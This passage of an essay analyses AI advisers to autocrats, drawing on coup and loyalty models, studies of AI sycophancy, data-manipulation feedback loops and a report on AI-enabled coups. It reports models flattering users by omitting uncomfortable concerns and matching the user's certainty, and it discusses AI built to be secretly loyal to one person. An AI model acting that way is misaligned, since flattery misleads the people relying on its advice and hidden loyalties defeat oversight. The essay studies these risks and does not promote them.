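In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers avoid able subordinates because an able subordinate is better at judging when to change sides. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes work in progress with two colleagues in which a dictator's right-hand man can also try to replace him in a coup. A forecasting system would gain nothing from a bribe and could not become ruler. If disloyalty were the ruler's only concern, he could therefore have a competent adviser without the risk.

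But people would read the system's forecasts, and they could still change sides. An accurate AI assessment of the ruler's position would turn a mediocre loyalist into a well-informed one, who would betray the ruler for a smaller bribe. If the whole council received it, every member would learn at the same time that the ruler was vulnerable. A ruler who understood this would keep such assessments to himself. In the three-faction example, no insider defends an adviser that reports only to the ruler, and an insider gains more by taking control of it than if it reported to any other audience.

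A forecast of the grain harvest is less dangerous than a forecast of the ruler's chances of survival, but ambitious insiders can still use news of a coming famine to predict when the ruler will be weak.

The ruler also has to worry about the engineers. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a later model that also concerns loyalty and competence, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He then values loyalty even more, and his decisions get worse. Such a ruler would probably judge the people who build and run his AI by their loyalty too, and might choose a weaker system from a company he trusts over a better one from a company he doesn't. In Abu Dhabi, for instance, the president's brother chairs the company that developed IHC's AI board observer.

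A statistician pressured by a minister can resign or tell a colleague. Most people under such pressure keep quiet, but the minister cannot be sure they will. An AI adviser cannot warn its owner that an outsider is asking for favours unless someone has set it up to do so. Anyone who takes control of the AI therefore has fewer people to fear, though rarely none, because the technician who changes its settings can still leak.

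### Flattery without a tyrant

Even an AI that nobody has tampered with may slant its advice to please its user. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Researchers call the result sycophancy, and it is often hard to notice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms, including omission, in which the model leaves out relevant but uncomfortable concerns, and certainty matching, in which it adjusts its confidence to the user's. A ruler who is sure of a harvest of 25 million tonnes might receive a confident account of how the country could achieve it, accurate in every sentence but omitting the crop samples that point to 18 million.

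*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted flattering models more, and argues that this gives developers little incentive to correct the flattery.

It is less clear whether flattery makes decisions worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people problems such as allocating investments, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the problem with an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet on average the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings and, in problems with a right answer, slightly improved accuracy. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the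 AI would push people further towards their initial leanings.

The likely explanation is that even sycophantic answers contained facts and objections that people had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, much of this benefit disappeared, but people's choices were still no more extreme than those of participants without AI. Users also found the more sycophantic version less useful and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding about trust. The 2025 study compared a flattering model with one designed to resist flattery, mainly on personal conflicts.

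These results count against the simple prediction that any AI will become a ruler's yes-man. But they may not fully apply to an autocrat, who, unlike the participants, can punish the AI's developers for an unwelcome answer. Because the developers know this, they might give him a more sycophantic adviser than any company would sell to the public.

Insiders with their own access to the adviser could test whether it tells users what they want to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 54 other models the same questions twice, once from a user leaning each way, and found that most were about as sycophantic as their own, with no clear trend over time. A minister could likewise ask the council's adviser to forecast the harvest twice, first as someone expecting 25 million tonnes and then as someone expecting 15 million. If the forecast changes with the stated expectation, the adviser is matching its user.

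### When everyone's copy is wrong

Comparing copies can reveal that someone has altered one of them, but not an error that they all share. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022), a *Foreign Affairs* essay on how AI may mislead autocrats, describes a loop that could produce such an error. Officials improve a statistic on which their careers depend, and an AI system learns from the result. The leaders' beliefs also shape what the system looks for and what counts as success, so its output reflects those beliefs back at them with an air of objectivity. Officials then act on the output and generate more data that fit it.

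Democracies have the same problem. If police send more officers to districts with many arrests, those officers will make more arrests there, and the data will seem to justify the decision. But residents can complain in public. In an autocracy they usually cannot, so the error can keep growing.

Farrell and colleagues cite China's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi presented as a triumph of big data and smart technology. He later acknowledged that some officials had met their targets by moving poor people out of their village homes and into city apartments. Any system that relied on the official figures would have recorded a success. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly describe data as political capital, with local officials reporting fewer incidents when the leadership wants stability and more threats when it wants vigilance. Processing such numbers with an algorithm can make them look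 more reliable than they are.

The essay offered little systematic evidence. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, calls the essay's arguments plausibility claims and points to a better test by Eddie Yang. Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to identify politically sensitive content. The model did poorly because it had learned from people who were already censoring themselves. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped, but uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers made the model significantly more accurate.

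Yang measured how well a system identifies sensitive speech, which is a different task from advising a government. Today's large language models are also trained on vast amounts of text from freer countries, so they start with much of the outside information that Yang's model lacked. But a ministry's adviser still has to get this month's grain stocks or unemployment figures from the state's own records, and training on foreign text won't correct errors in them.

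Insiders who wanted honest advice would therefore have to protect the adviser's data as well as its software. Some of them have figures that officials elsewhere cannot easily manipulate. A trade minister can compare reported exports with what other countries record as imports, and an army may have satellite images of the fields. Sharing this evidence would make the common adviser more accurate, but each faction would lose an advantage over the others. In a regime of rival factions, many would prefer to keep the evidence to themselves.

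### If the ruler no longer needs insiders

All these arguments assume that the ruler depends on insiders. In a 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. Leaders have always needed other people to fight, gather information and run the state, and those people have sometimes refused. AI systems could do this work for whoever controls them. They also warn that someone could build AI that is secretly loyal to one person, or keep the most capable systems for a small group.

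If this happened, the adviser's only protectors would lose their power. Pinochet failed in October 1988 because he needed the police to open the streets and the other commanders to sign his decree. A ruler with automated police and no need for signatures would not have needed their cooperation. In Boix and Svolik's terms, AI would increase the ruler's own share of power until no coalition of insiders could remove him.

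Today's AI advisers are far from this. Software that estimates the cost of a housing programme cannot replace a general or a provincial governor. It mostly saves time for the officials around them. Surveillance is a more immediate danger to insiders. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI is bad at finding dissidents because there are so few of them. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people to find ten real threats, it will falsely flag about 10,000 others.

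That protection is much weaker at the top. Suppose a ruler watches 200 senior insiders, four of whom are plotting. The same system would catch all four most of the time and falsely accuse only about two of the others. The assumed accuracy is generous, because there are few past plots to learn from and careful plotters leave their phones behind. But a ruler willing to purge colleagues on suspicion might accept two mistakes, and insiders who know about the system will be more afraid to speak to each other. AI could therefore reduce insiders' ability to act together long before it replaced them.

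Relying on AI instead of people creates a danger for the ruler too. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use people to control it. The same applies to a ruler who dismisses the officials able to tell him that his system is wrong or serving someone else. He might keep a few rival experts to check the system, as leaders now keep rival intelligence services. These experts and the people who run the data centres would be new insiders, who could protect an honest AI adviser from tampering but would also be in the best position to tamper with it.

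Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that several independent bodies share access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. In an autocracy, insiders can demand their own copies of these systems and a vote on changes to them only while the ruler still needs their support. Insiders are tempted to wait, because the early systems look like clerical tools and the first faction to object takes the greatest risk.
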